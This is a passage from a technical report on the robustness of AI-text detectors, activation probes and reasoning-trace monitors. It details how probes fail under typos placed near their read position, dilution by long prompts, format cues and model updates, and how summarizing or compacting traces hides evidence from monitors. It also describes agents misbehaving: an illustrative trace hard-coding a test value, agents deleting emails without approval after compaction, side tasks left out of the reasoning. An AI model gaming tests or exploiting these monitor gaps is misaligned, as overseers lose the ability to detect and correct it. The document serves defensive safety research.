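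*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) raises another objection to scores that estimate a person's contribution from how well their prompt predicts the final text. When a prompt asked the model to copy a few random ID strings included in it, the "human" score rose by between a third and half of its scale. The same articles could average 85% or 15% human depending on which prompt was on record. An order number in an ordinary prompt could presumably raise the score too, but by less. Amin and colleagues conclude that such scores need separate evidence of what the person added and how the text was produced.

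### Declining to give a verdict

A detector can also abstain when it is likely to be wrong, and the best evidence for doing so comes from short texts. At its default threshold, the Kazakh classifier flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages but 24.4% of the same passages cut to their first 50 words. The machine texts in that study were shorter than the human ones, so brevity counted as a sign of machine writing. MELD shows a similar pattern in English, with a false positive rate of 1.6% overall and 5.5% for texts of up to 192 words. Refusing to judge short passages would avoid many of these false positives.

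Abstaining is harder with polished texts, because the detector can't identify them by length and would first have to recognize the polishing. Tang and colleagues recommend human review and evidence independent of the detector before any decision about authorship or misconduct. For the researcher's essay, that evidence could be an earlier draft.

### The Code's judgment on forensic detection

The European Commission's Code of Practice uses the term "forensic detection" for methods that look for AI content without relying on a mark. Measure 2.2 allows companies to offer such a method for output from their own systems that has lost its marks. The drafters did not consider forensic detection mature enough to meet the quality requirements of Article 50(2) and the Code, so the measure is optional and companies may restrict the results to verified experts until better methods appear. Measure 2.3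 requires companies to indicate, where technically feasible, whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or forensic detection. It also allows them to show how much of the content is AI-generated, as a proportion, and where it is.

This judgment still looks right for edited and translated text, though the September scores on RAID might suggest it was too cautious, at least for unedited English text. The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years. To meet the Code's requirements by the next review, a detector would have to keep false accusations rare among people who use AI only to correct their writing.

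## Probes under typing errors, formatting and changes to the model

Watermarks, file labels and writing style are properties of a finished text or file. A probe instead reads a model's activations while the model is processing a message, so translating or polishing the answer afterwards cannot affect the probe's result. That result does depend on the wording of the input and on the model itself, and both change often.

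Companies accept this dependence because probes add almost no computation. They read activations that the model produces anyway. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

### How a linear probe works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 of them. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for each token, so a probe's developer has to choose which layer and which token to read. The last token of the user's message is a common choice because the model has processed the whole message by then.

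If x is the list of numbers at that point, a linear probe computes

score = w · x + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and w · x is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. Training on labeled examples sets w and the constant b so that malicious messages score higher than benign ones. The operator then chooses a threshold, such as a score that only 1% of benign messages reach.

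The same product can be written in terms of lengths and an angle:

w · x = |w| |x| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Suppose w has length 1, x has length 10, b is zero and the threshold is 4. A malicious message whose activation is at 60 degrees to w scores 5, so the probe flags it. If a typing error turns the activation 10 degrees further away from w, the score drops to 3.4 and the probe misses the message. An activation can also turn sideways and keep its angle to w, which leaves the score unchanged. A large rotation therefore makes a wrong verdict possible but not certain.

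The model's answer can stay the same because the model draws on the activations of all the tokens in the message, while this kind of probe reads the activation of only one. In an example from David and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of "Crance" instead of "France". The typo rotates the activation that the probe reads by 44 degrees, but Llama-3.1-8B still answers "Paris".

### Where a typing error does damage

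David and colleagues put neighboring-key typos into 100 prompts and ran them through Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In all three models, the activation vector at the misspelled token rotated by 43 to 56 degrees, with no clear trend from early to late layers. Its length hardly changed.

An error's effect on the activations fades within about ten tokens, so errors do the most damage close to where the probe reads. In Llama-3.1-8B, a typo ten tokens before the end rotated the activation at the last token by only 4.7 degrees. Replacing the final question mark with a slash rotated it by 26.4 degrees, about three quarters of the average difference between two separate prompts.

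This explains why about three small errors cut the probe's TPR by 12 percentage points. The researchers combined up to five errors: a period in place of the final question mark, a typo in the last word, another typo a few words earlier, a misplaced capital, and an added or missing final period. Most of these are at the end of the message, where the probe reads.

Choosing a new threshold does not recover the loss. The errors lower the scores of malicious messages more than they raise the scores of benign ones, so the two groups overlap more.

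The combination of errors is a stress test. Each error is common, but David and colleagues do not claim that real users make this particular set. They also tested probes only on Llama-3.1-8B. The other two models show similar rotations, which suggests that their probes would have the same problem, but the size of the loss could be quite different.

### Clustered and scattered errors

A probe that reads more than one token is less affected by any single error. David and colleagues compared five designs, first with errors clustered near the end and then with a typo in every second word. The table gives the change in TPR at 1% FPR, in percentage points.

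| Probe | Errors near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network, average of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, and a MultiMax probe uses only the highest-scoring ones. Both can largely ignore damaged tokens, wherever they are. The probe that averages all tokens equally does best when only a few are damaged and worst when damage is spread throughout the text.

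The probe's position matters more than its complexity. A small neural network at the last token lost 12.5 points under the clustered errors, about the same as a linear probe there.

Scattered typos also affect the model itself. David and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare 594 pairs of answers to clean and misspelled prompts, and it judged that the model being tested had understood the request the same way in 94.6% of pairs. With the clustered errors, 82% to 96% of the answers were substantially the same, depending on the model and type of prompt, but with a typo in every second word only 50% to 76% were. So when a probe fails on such text, the model may not be handling the message normally either.

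### Reading after a fixed suffix

David and colleagues add a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens after the user's message, so that a single-token probe can read at a position after the typos. The suffix does not affect the model's answer. As the model processes the message, it stores intermediate results for each token in a cache. The software adds the suffix on a temporary branch of this cache, and a probe trained to read at the end of the suffix scores the message there. The software then discards the branch, and the model answers from the original end of the message.

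With this change, the probe caught 98.7% of malicious messages with the clustered errors and 99.3% of those without them. It also did better on clean text than the original probe.

Training the original probe on misspelled messages helped less. Each training message had a random combination of errors, and the probe caught 93.8% of the malicious messages in the stress test, 3.7 percentage points fewer than on clean text. Such training works best when its errors resemble the ones users later make, while the suffix does not require anyone to predict those errors.

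The suffix added little delay, less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

Unfamiliar messages are a bigger problem than typos. When David and colleagues tested the original probe on datasets they had left out of its training, it caught only 38.9% of malicious messages at a false positive rate of 1%, even without added errors. The suffix raised this to 47.2%.

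### Mistaking a format for a test

A probe can look accurate because it has learned to recognize a format. Some researchers train probes to detect whether a model's activations distinguish tests from real use, since a model that can distinguish the two may behave better during tests. But the test questions in their training data are often multiple-choice, while the real messages are free text, so a probe can separate them by format alone.

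In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested whether probes for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.1-8B respond to the format of a prompt. A probe trained in the usual way flagged 98.8% of standard test questions as tests and none of the real chat messages. When Devbunova had another model rewrite chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe flagged 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting messages in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

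This is false evidence, because the new layout adds the signal the probe detects. If a customer pastes a real questionnaire into a chat, an operator using such a probe could wrongly conclude that the model's activations register a test. The probe also made the opposite error, flagging none of the conversational messages that stood in for tests.

Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, so that format no longer revealed a message's purpose. The probe wrongly flagged only 7.2% of the reformatted chat messages as tests and recognized all of the conversational test messages. These results are encouraging, but the messages used to train and evaluate the probe came from the same collections. The probe may have learned what distinguishes those collections, and it could still fail on other kinds of prompts.

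### Long prompts and conversations

Length can hide a malicious request from a probe that averages over the whole prompt. Such a probe computes

score = (1 / n) Σ w · x_j + b

where n is the number of tokens and x_j is the activation at token j. Suppose each token of a 20-token malicious request contributes 8, every other token contributes −1, and the threshold is 0. In a 100-token message, the average is 0.8 and the probe raises an alarm. If a user adds a software project that brings the prompt to 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1. The request is unchanged, but the probe misses it.

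Taking the highest token score instead of the average avoids this dilution but causes false alarms. If one benign token in a million scores above the threshold and tokens are independent, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of containing such a token, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

A compromise is to average the scores over short windows and take the highest average. With ten-token windows, a single stray token scoring 8 among tokens scoring −1 gives an average of −0.1, which is below the threshold, while a window inside the malicious request still averages 8.

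*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared such designs at Google DeepMind. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. All but one were trained only on shorter prompts. The researchers created long prompts by combining short requests with public code, and the benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives the share of attacks each probe missed and the share of harmless material it wrongly flagged.

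| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention, highest token only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
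| Attention in ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |

The first two designs work reasonably well on short prompts but are nearly useless on long ones. The window design handles both. The last row shows that an attention probe trained on long prompts can also handle both, but including them made training 22 times as expensive. In both cases, the evidence was still in the activations, but the original probes combined it badly.

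Probes do worse on conversations. The window probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns, and the two designs that missed few of them flagged most of the harmless conversations about security. The number of turns doesn't fully explain these results, because the attacks also become explicit only gradually.

Operators can send the cases a probe is uncertain about to a slower monitor. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain. The overall error was lower than with either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. This kind of work informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

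### Batch size and numerical precision

Even the same message does not always produce exactly the same activations, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can therefore affect the result. If a computer rounds to three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4. Adding the two 0.4s first and then adding 100 gives 101. A server that processes several users' messages together may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes.

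Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size and number format affect 768 probes in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. The probes judged whether film reviews were positive and whether text messages were spam. Khatri ran them with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, using float32, which has 32 bits per number, and the less precise float16 and bfloat16, which have 16.

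At the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed. When Khatri used float32 and varied only the batch size, none of the 201,960 verdicts changed, at the prompt or later.

Small differences have larger effects once the model starts to write. If two next words are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs. In bfloat16, runs with different batch sizes had diverged by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. Across all comparisons at the twentieth token, the probe's verdict changed in 12.9% of cases where the texts had diverged and in 0.15% of cases where they had not.

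The probes were about as accurate on the diverged texts, so the evidence was not lost in these cases. Their results differed mainly because the answers differed. An investigator who reruns a prompt to check an earlier alarm may therefore get a different probe result because the model has written a different answer. Running the saved text of the original answer through the model again avoids this problem.

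Khatri compared individual verdicts because average accuracy hid most of the change. At the twentieth token, accuracy moved by 0.31 percentage points, while 2.76% of verdicts changed. Safety probes might be less stable than the probes Khatri tested, because film reviews and spam are fairly easy to classify and commercial servers often use larger batches.

One combination, Gemma-3-4B in float16, did destroy evidence because some of the model's activations exceeded the largest number that the format can hold. At the three deeper layers that Khatri recorded, the results were no longer valid numbers, so no probe could have used them. An operator would have to run the prompt again in another format.

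### Quantization and fine-tuning

Changes to the model's weights can affect a probe even when the input stays the same. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. According to *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026), serving models with 4-bit weights is standard practice, and the evidence on whether probes still work after quantization is contested. Fine-tuning trains the model further, often with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights.

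Measurements are still scarce. Duan (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, by training linear probes on two open models, changing the models in twelve ways and retesting the unchanged probes. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that the model should refuse. The table shows most of the results, with QLoRA meaning LoRA applied to a quantized model.

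| Change to the model | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 AUROC | Fell below 0.70 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization fitted to sample data, weights only | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA fine-tuning | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

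Duan suggests that quantization does little harm because its designers try to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning can freely rearrange the activations. The difference is large and appeared in both models. The percentages are less precise than they look, because many of the 2,520 results come from probes that differ only in layer or training sample.

The loss in performance also depended on what the probe detected. Across all the changes, 57.1% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 7.9% of the probes for requests the model should refuse. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may have altered the activations that the personal-information probes relied on.

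*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found similar losses. After small updates that trained Qwen2.5-3B to refuse harmful requests, standard probes lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC.

High similarity between activations or directions before and after a change is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* points out that random error limits how closely even two estimates of the same direction can agree. A similarity of 0.996 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sample size and the agreement expected by chance.

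### A threshold that no longer fits

A probe can keep its AUROC after an update and still give many more false alarms. Suppose the scores of benign messages follow a bell curve and 1% of them reach the alarm threshold. If an update raises every score, benign or malicious, by 1.3 standard deviations of the benign scores, 15% of benign messages will then reach the threshold. AUROC stays the same because the messages remain in the same order.

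Shire and Kim (2026) report a similar result in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set a probe's threshold on the original version of Mistral-7B, then used the same probe and threshold on the version its developer had trained to follow instructions. The false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%, while AUROC fell by less than 0.006.

That is a bigger change than most updates to a deployed model. The next table shows four updates from one instruction-trained version to the next, again with the old probe and threshold. The second column compares the false positive rate after each update with the rate before it.

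| Update | False positive rate | TPR before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3 times | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 times | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 times | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The Mistral update is the most worrying, because the probe missed far more harmful prompts while also raising fewer false alarms. An operator who tracked only false alarms might think the probe had improved. In the Llama and Qwen updates, the standard text placed around each prompt changed along with the weights, so the results do not isolate the effect of the new weights.

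Safety training can raise a safety probe's false positive rate more than general training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training safer models. At the worst layer, the false positive rate rose to 21 times its target. The same amount of training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, raised it to 1.6 times the target.

None of the 18 results that Shire and Kim report for released models shows an AUROC drop of 0.05 or more, although drops that large were common in Duan's fine-tuning tests. The probe designs may explain part of the difference. Duan's probes read only the last token and covered six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens and chose the layer that worked best before the update.

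The operator can correct a shifted threshold by running stored benign prompts through the updated model and setting a new threshold from their scores. In the tests that included the original Mistral example, this brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target. It did not always restore detection. In the Mistral example, the true positive rate was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after it with the new threshold.

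A probe may fail with little drop in its confidence, so an operator who does not check its accuracy may get no warning. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* simulated small shifts in the numbers that a safety classifier reads. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than chance, but the classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%. The shifts were artificial, so the result doesn't indicate how often a real update would cause such a failure.

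### Tools that describe activations in words

Some newer tools produce a written description of an activation instead of a score. In a natural language autoencoder, one model writes the description and another tries to reconstruct the activation from it. A close reconstruction suggests that the description contains much of the original information.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether such tools still work after someone fine-tunes the model they were built for. They used 20 versions of each of four models, all lightly fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. Reconstruction improved for Qwen2.5-7B, changed little for two Gemma models and clearly worsened for Llama-3.3-70B. The original tool was unusable for Qwen2.5-Coder, which its developer had trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens.

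The losses in Llama-3.3-70B were several times larger on prompts about the secret word than on neutral ones. An investigator who wants to know what fine-tuning changed will ask about the subjects it affected, so a check on neutral prompts would overstate the tool's reliability for that purpose. Even so, the tool's reconstructions for the fine-tuned Llama models remained about as good as those for the unmodified Qwen model.

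### What a refitted probe can recover

Most of the evidence that probes lose after fine-tuning is still in the model's activations, but the old probes misread it. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models' activations recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC across 42 cases. For example, the updated models still distinguished messages with personal information from messages without it, but along a different direction in the activations.

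Training a new probe requires labeled examples. A cheaper method converts the new activations into the old format and keeps the old probe:

score = w · (Ax) + b

Here x comes from the updated model, and the matrix A maps it to an estimate of the activation the old model would have produced. To find A, the operator runs the same unlabeled messages through both models. Duan repaired all 111 damaged probes this way in one set of tests, but under a lenient standard that counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70.

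Such a repair may still leave the threshold in the wrong place. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting A. Both preserved AUROC, but one missed the target false positive rate by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. An operator should therefore set the threshold again after converting the activations.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* tries to avoid the problem by describing each activation by its angular distances from the activations of a set of reference examples. If an update rotates all the activations together, these distances stay the same. With one version, probes lost at most 0.004 AUROC on average after quantization and less than 0.05 after each fine-tuning update to Qwen2.5-3B. Another version reduced the losses on that model but increased them on Qwen2.5-7B.

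All these measurements of reused probes come from open models with at most 9 billion parameters, so the size of the losses in leading commercial models is uncertain. The repairs depend on what the operator has kept. Converting activations requires the old model or activations saved from it, and setting a new threshold requires benign messages to run through the new model.

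## Reasoning traces and agent logs that are summarized, translated or shortened

Unlike a probe, which depends on the numbers inside a model, a monitor of reasoning depends on the words the model writes. Software often summarizes, translates or cuts those words before the monitor reads them. Some models also write fewer words, which leaves less evidence to preserve.

### What a monitor looks for

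UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which overseers can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Overseers may be looking for mistakes, unauthorized actions or an unapproved strategy.

An agent's reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, and a purpose that its actions leave unclear. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, gives an early example in which a frontier model had to fix a small code repository. The model's reasoning revealed reward hacking, which means gaming the check on a task instead of doing the task. Later that year, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which had contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, described monitoring a model's reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity.

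The evidence is sometimes a single sentence. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that adds up a shop's monthly sales, and it writes this reasoning:

> The March total should be 41,200, but the program gives 40,950. The missing 250 may be a refund that it subtracts twice. I can't find the refund in the data. I'll just make the function return 41,200 for March so the test passes. Then I'll rename the columns and run the tests again.

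An accurate summary might read: "The agent looked into a difference of 250 in the March total, considered a double-counted refund, changed the function, renamed the columns and reran the tests." But "changed the function" could describe either an honest repair or a faked one, so a monitor that reads only the summary has no reason to raise an alarm. A better monitor would not help, because the summary omits the evidence needed to tell them apart.

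A monitor that also reads the code could still find the fixed number in the program. In other cases, the action looks innocent and only the reasoning explains it. For example, an agent that emails a file to an outside address may be following an instruction or leaking the file.

Repetition protects the evidence to some extent. If a summary kept a random fifth of the sentences, a single telling sentence would have a 20% chance of being kept, and the chance of keeping at least one of five such sentences would be 67%. Real summarizers do not choose at random, so they might keep a surprising remark more often than this, or drop it more often because it does not affect the result.

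### Summaries in place of raw reasoning

Developers who call Anthropic's and OpenAI's models from their own software, through an API, receive short summaries instead of raw reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reported in March that DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral exposed raw reasoning both in their apps and through their APIs. It also listed Anthropic's API as returning raw reasoning, but the report that it returns summaries dates from August and probably better reflects current practice.

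Providers may withhold the full text because competitors could train their own models on it, and because the reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). A provider can still run its own monitor on the raw text, so the summary mainly limits oversight by customers and outside researchers.

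Some outside evaluators get more access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, received raw reasoning from the developers that took part in its pilot assessment of frontier risks. Google DeepMind has said it may grant such access when a specific safety question justifies it. Davies and Bearman recommend that all frontier developers give qualified third parties raw traces, because without them outsiders cannot check a developer's other claims about its models' reasoning.

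To measure how much accuracy a monitor loses when it reads summaries, a researcher would have to run it on both the original and summarized versions of the same traces and compare its error rates. Few such comparisons seem to be public, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

A related experiment suggests that summarizers can omit basic facts. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), a small reasoning model had to solve 64 multiplication problems in order. After every 2,048 tokens, the software replaced its reasoning with the original question and a summary of at most 256 tokens. Only 51.8% of the summaries from an untrained summarizer stated which problems the model had already solved. Training the summarizer raised the share to 90.0%.

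The model needed that information to continue, and there is even less reason for a summary to include a remark that matters only to a monitor. But the solver had just 1.5 billion parameters and the summaries were very short, so the result is weak evidence of how well a commercial summarizer preserves signs of misbehavior.

### Translation, truncation and tidying

Translation is less of a threat to reasoning traces than to text watermarks, because any competent translation would keep the meaning of the sentence about returning 41,200. The risk is in milder cases, where the evidence depends on tone. If a model writes that it will "fudge" a figure and the translation uses a word closer to "adjust", the monitor reads what looks like an ordinary correction.

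Translation can also recover evidence from reasoning that is hard to read. Some frontier models have drifted away from standard English in their reasoning and use words in ways that people find unnatural. Davies and Bearman describe an OpenAI report on a case of misaligned agent activity. The report printed "plain-language interpretations" next to the original reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original. A bad translation can create false evidence by giving an ambiguous phrase an incriminating meaning, but readers can check for this if both versions are printed.

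When software truncates a trace, whether evidence survives depends on its position. A monitor that receives only the last 2,000 tokens of a 10,000-token trace will miss a plan that the model stated at the beginning and never repeated. Because truncation, unlike summarizing, ignores content, an operator can at least predict which part of the trace the monitor will not receive.

Tidying is more selective. A program that turns raw reasoning into a clean list of steps will naturally remove false starts, repetitions and corrections, some of which a monitor needs. For example, an agent may write "Wait, the user told me not to touch this file" just before it edits the file. If that remark is removed, the edit looks like an oversight, and the monitor can't see that the agent had registered the instruction.

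### Rules that disappear in compaction

Agents that work for hours produce more text than a model can take in at once. When the text nears that limit, the software that runs the agent has a model summarize the work so far, discards the earlier history and lets the agent continue from the summary. This process is called compaction, and most widely used coding agents do it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta AI, reported that the AI agent OpenClaw had rapidly deleted emails from her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and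 the agent received a scripted message to carry on, such as "continue."

The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the instruction (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where it kept it (8%). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

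In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found much the same pattern across seven models and 1,323 test episodes. Compaction raised the rate of rule violations from 0% to 30%. The agents never broke a rule that the summary kept, but they broke 38% of those it left out. The effect was 8.3 times larger for an organization's own policies than for firm safety norms. This makes sense if models learn general norms in training, while a company's refund policy, for example, appears only in the context.

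The share of rules that survive depends heavily on the conditions. In their main tests, Wang and colleagues inserted an instruction into long histories, and the compactors kept it 17% of the time on average. Retention reached about 90% in one collection when the history was only 10,000 tokens long. It was usually higher when the instruction came near the end, and somewhat higher when the instruction was marked as important. Many of these histories were made artificially by joining separate sessions on similar topics. But in a set of coding sessions with naturally occurring constraints, no compactor kept more than 28.6%.

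Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much better retention in 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. The next summary kept 81% of the 269 constraints that users had stated. The rest did not disappear evenly:

| Type of instruction | Lost in the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

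Losing an instruction about what to build does less harm than losing a ban on touching a certain folder. The agent can often infer what to build from the files it has already written, but the ban may exist only in the conversation.

Losses also build up when an agent summarizes its history many times. In one benchmark, Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating while they rebuilt an existing program. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the prompt for the summaries had asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary draws on the one before it, so a rule that drops out once does not come back. The average number of missing rules was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for the older GPT-5.3-Codex. This may mean that newer models write better summaries.

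### What compaction takes from a monitor

Losing a rule affects oversight as well as the agent's behavior, because a monitor cannot judge whether an action was authorized without a record of what the user allowed. In one of the inbox sessions, the summary dropped the user's instruction to wait and described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. A monitor that read only the compacted history would see deletions that the user appeared to have requested, and would have good reason to approve them.

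These experiments track rules rather than signs of misbehavior. Still, Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary favors whatever it needs to continue the task. If they are right, a sentence like the one about returning 41,200 may also be dropped, because the agent can continue the task without it.

A rule missing from a summary can also be hard to interpret. In their runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so a lost rule cannot explain why it started. The researchers raise the possibility that an agent already breaking a rule is less likely to restate it in a summary. An investigator who finds a violation and a summary without the rule should therefore not conclude that the agent had simply lost the instruction.

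Agent software also saves space by clearing old tool outputs, the results an agent gets when it opens a file, runs a command or searches the web. The version Salle and colleagues tested keeps the tool's name and the agent's request in the history but replaces the result with a short placeholder. Suppose an agent opens a file that begins with a warning not to run it on live data, and then runs it on live data. With the output cleared, the monitor can see that the agent opened the file but not that the file contained a warning.

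Task performance is a poor indicator of such losses. On a benchmark in which agents reproduce research papers, clearing old tool outputs hardly changed any model's score. Removing the reasoning from earlier turns lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but had no clear effect on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer who chose a compaction method by its benchmark scores could therefore discard a whole run's reasoning without seeing a drop in score.

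A monitor that works from summaries of summaries would lose more information with each round, just as the agents do. If each round kept a revealing sentence 80% of the time, the sentence would have a 51% chance of surviving three rounds and an 11% chance of surviving ten.

Rules are fairly easy to protect because they come from identifiable places. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message, copy any standing instruction into a separate list and attach that list to every summary. The list included more than 90% of the instructions in each of their three main collections, and models given the list chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of test questions. Chen exempted the rules from compaction, which took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0%.

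Neither method preserves signs of misbehavior, which can appear anywhere in the agent's reasoning and take any form. To catch these signs, the monitor has to read the text before compaction, or someone has to keep the original log.

### Measuring monitorability

To test a monitor, researchers need cases in which they already know what the model did or what influenced it. They can create such cases by running a model on the same problem with and without a hint. If the answer changes to match the hint, the hint influenced it. The researchers then give the monitor only the run with the hint and test whether it can detect if the hint changed the answer.

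OpenAI condenses such results into a measure called g-mean². Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released code for it along with many of OpenAI's test problems. The measure multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it correctly passes:

g-mean² = TPR × (1 − FPR)

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and flags 10% of innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. If summaries cut the share of real cases caught to 40% and left false alarms unchanged, the score would fall to 0.36.

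Longer reasoning gives a monitor more chances to find a telling sentence, so a model can score worse because it writes less. Comparing traces of similar length helps to show whether length is the only reason. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) made this comparison between the open model gpt-oss-20b and a version of it with more controllable reasoning. The more controllable model wrote less on average, which explained part of its lower score on a set of science questions, but it also scored lower when both models wrote about 250 words. In other tests, the models had a side task that they were not told to hide, in addition to the main problem. Transcripts suggest that the more controllable model completed the side task without mentioning it in its reasoning.

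The harm from summarizing a reasoning trace depends partly on how much the reasoning adds to what the monitor could learn from the actions alone. Davies and Bearman recommend testing each monitor with only the actions, with only the reasoning and with everything. In the sales example, a monitor that reads the code may do equally well without the trace, so summarizing the trace would do little harm. The trace matters more when the actions are ambiguous.

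### Training for short reasoning

Every word of reasoning a model generates costs money, so developers have an incentive to train models to reason briefly. This training shortens the reasoning as the model writes it, so there is no fuller original where a monitor could look for the missing steps.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for reaching correct answers with less reasoning and measured the effect on its reasoning traces. Another language model rated each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output) and for legibility (whether a person could follow it unaided). The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two, so a trace with a coverage of 2 and a legibility of 4 scores √(2 × 4), or about 2.8.

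After 200 training steps, the researchers tried to restore the lost content by further training. They rewarded the model for reasoning that made its own output more predictable:

reward = (1 / |o|) × [log p(o | x, z) − log p̄(o | x)]

Here x is the prompt, z is the reasoning, and o is the output, which is |o| tokens long. The first probability is the probability of the output given the reasoning that led to it. The second, p̄, is the probability of the same output averaged over all the traces the model wrote for that prompt.

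In the sales program, suppose the faked repair has a probability of 0.8 after the trace that mentions returning 41,200, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three other traces. The average of the four is 0.3, so the expression in brackets is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four traces, the expression would be 0. The reward therefore favors traces that disclose what the model is about to do. On average, it estimates the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, which is the same quantity used in the data-processing inequality.

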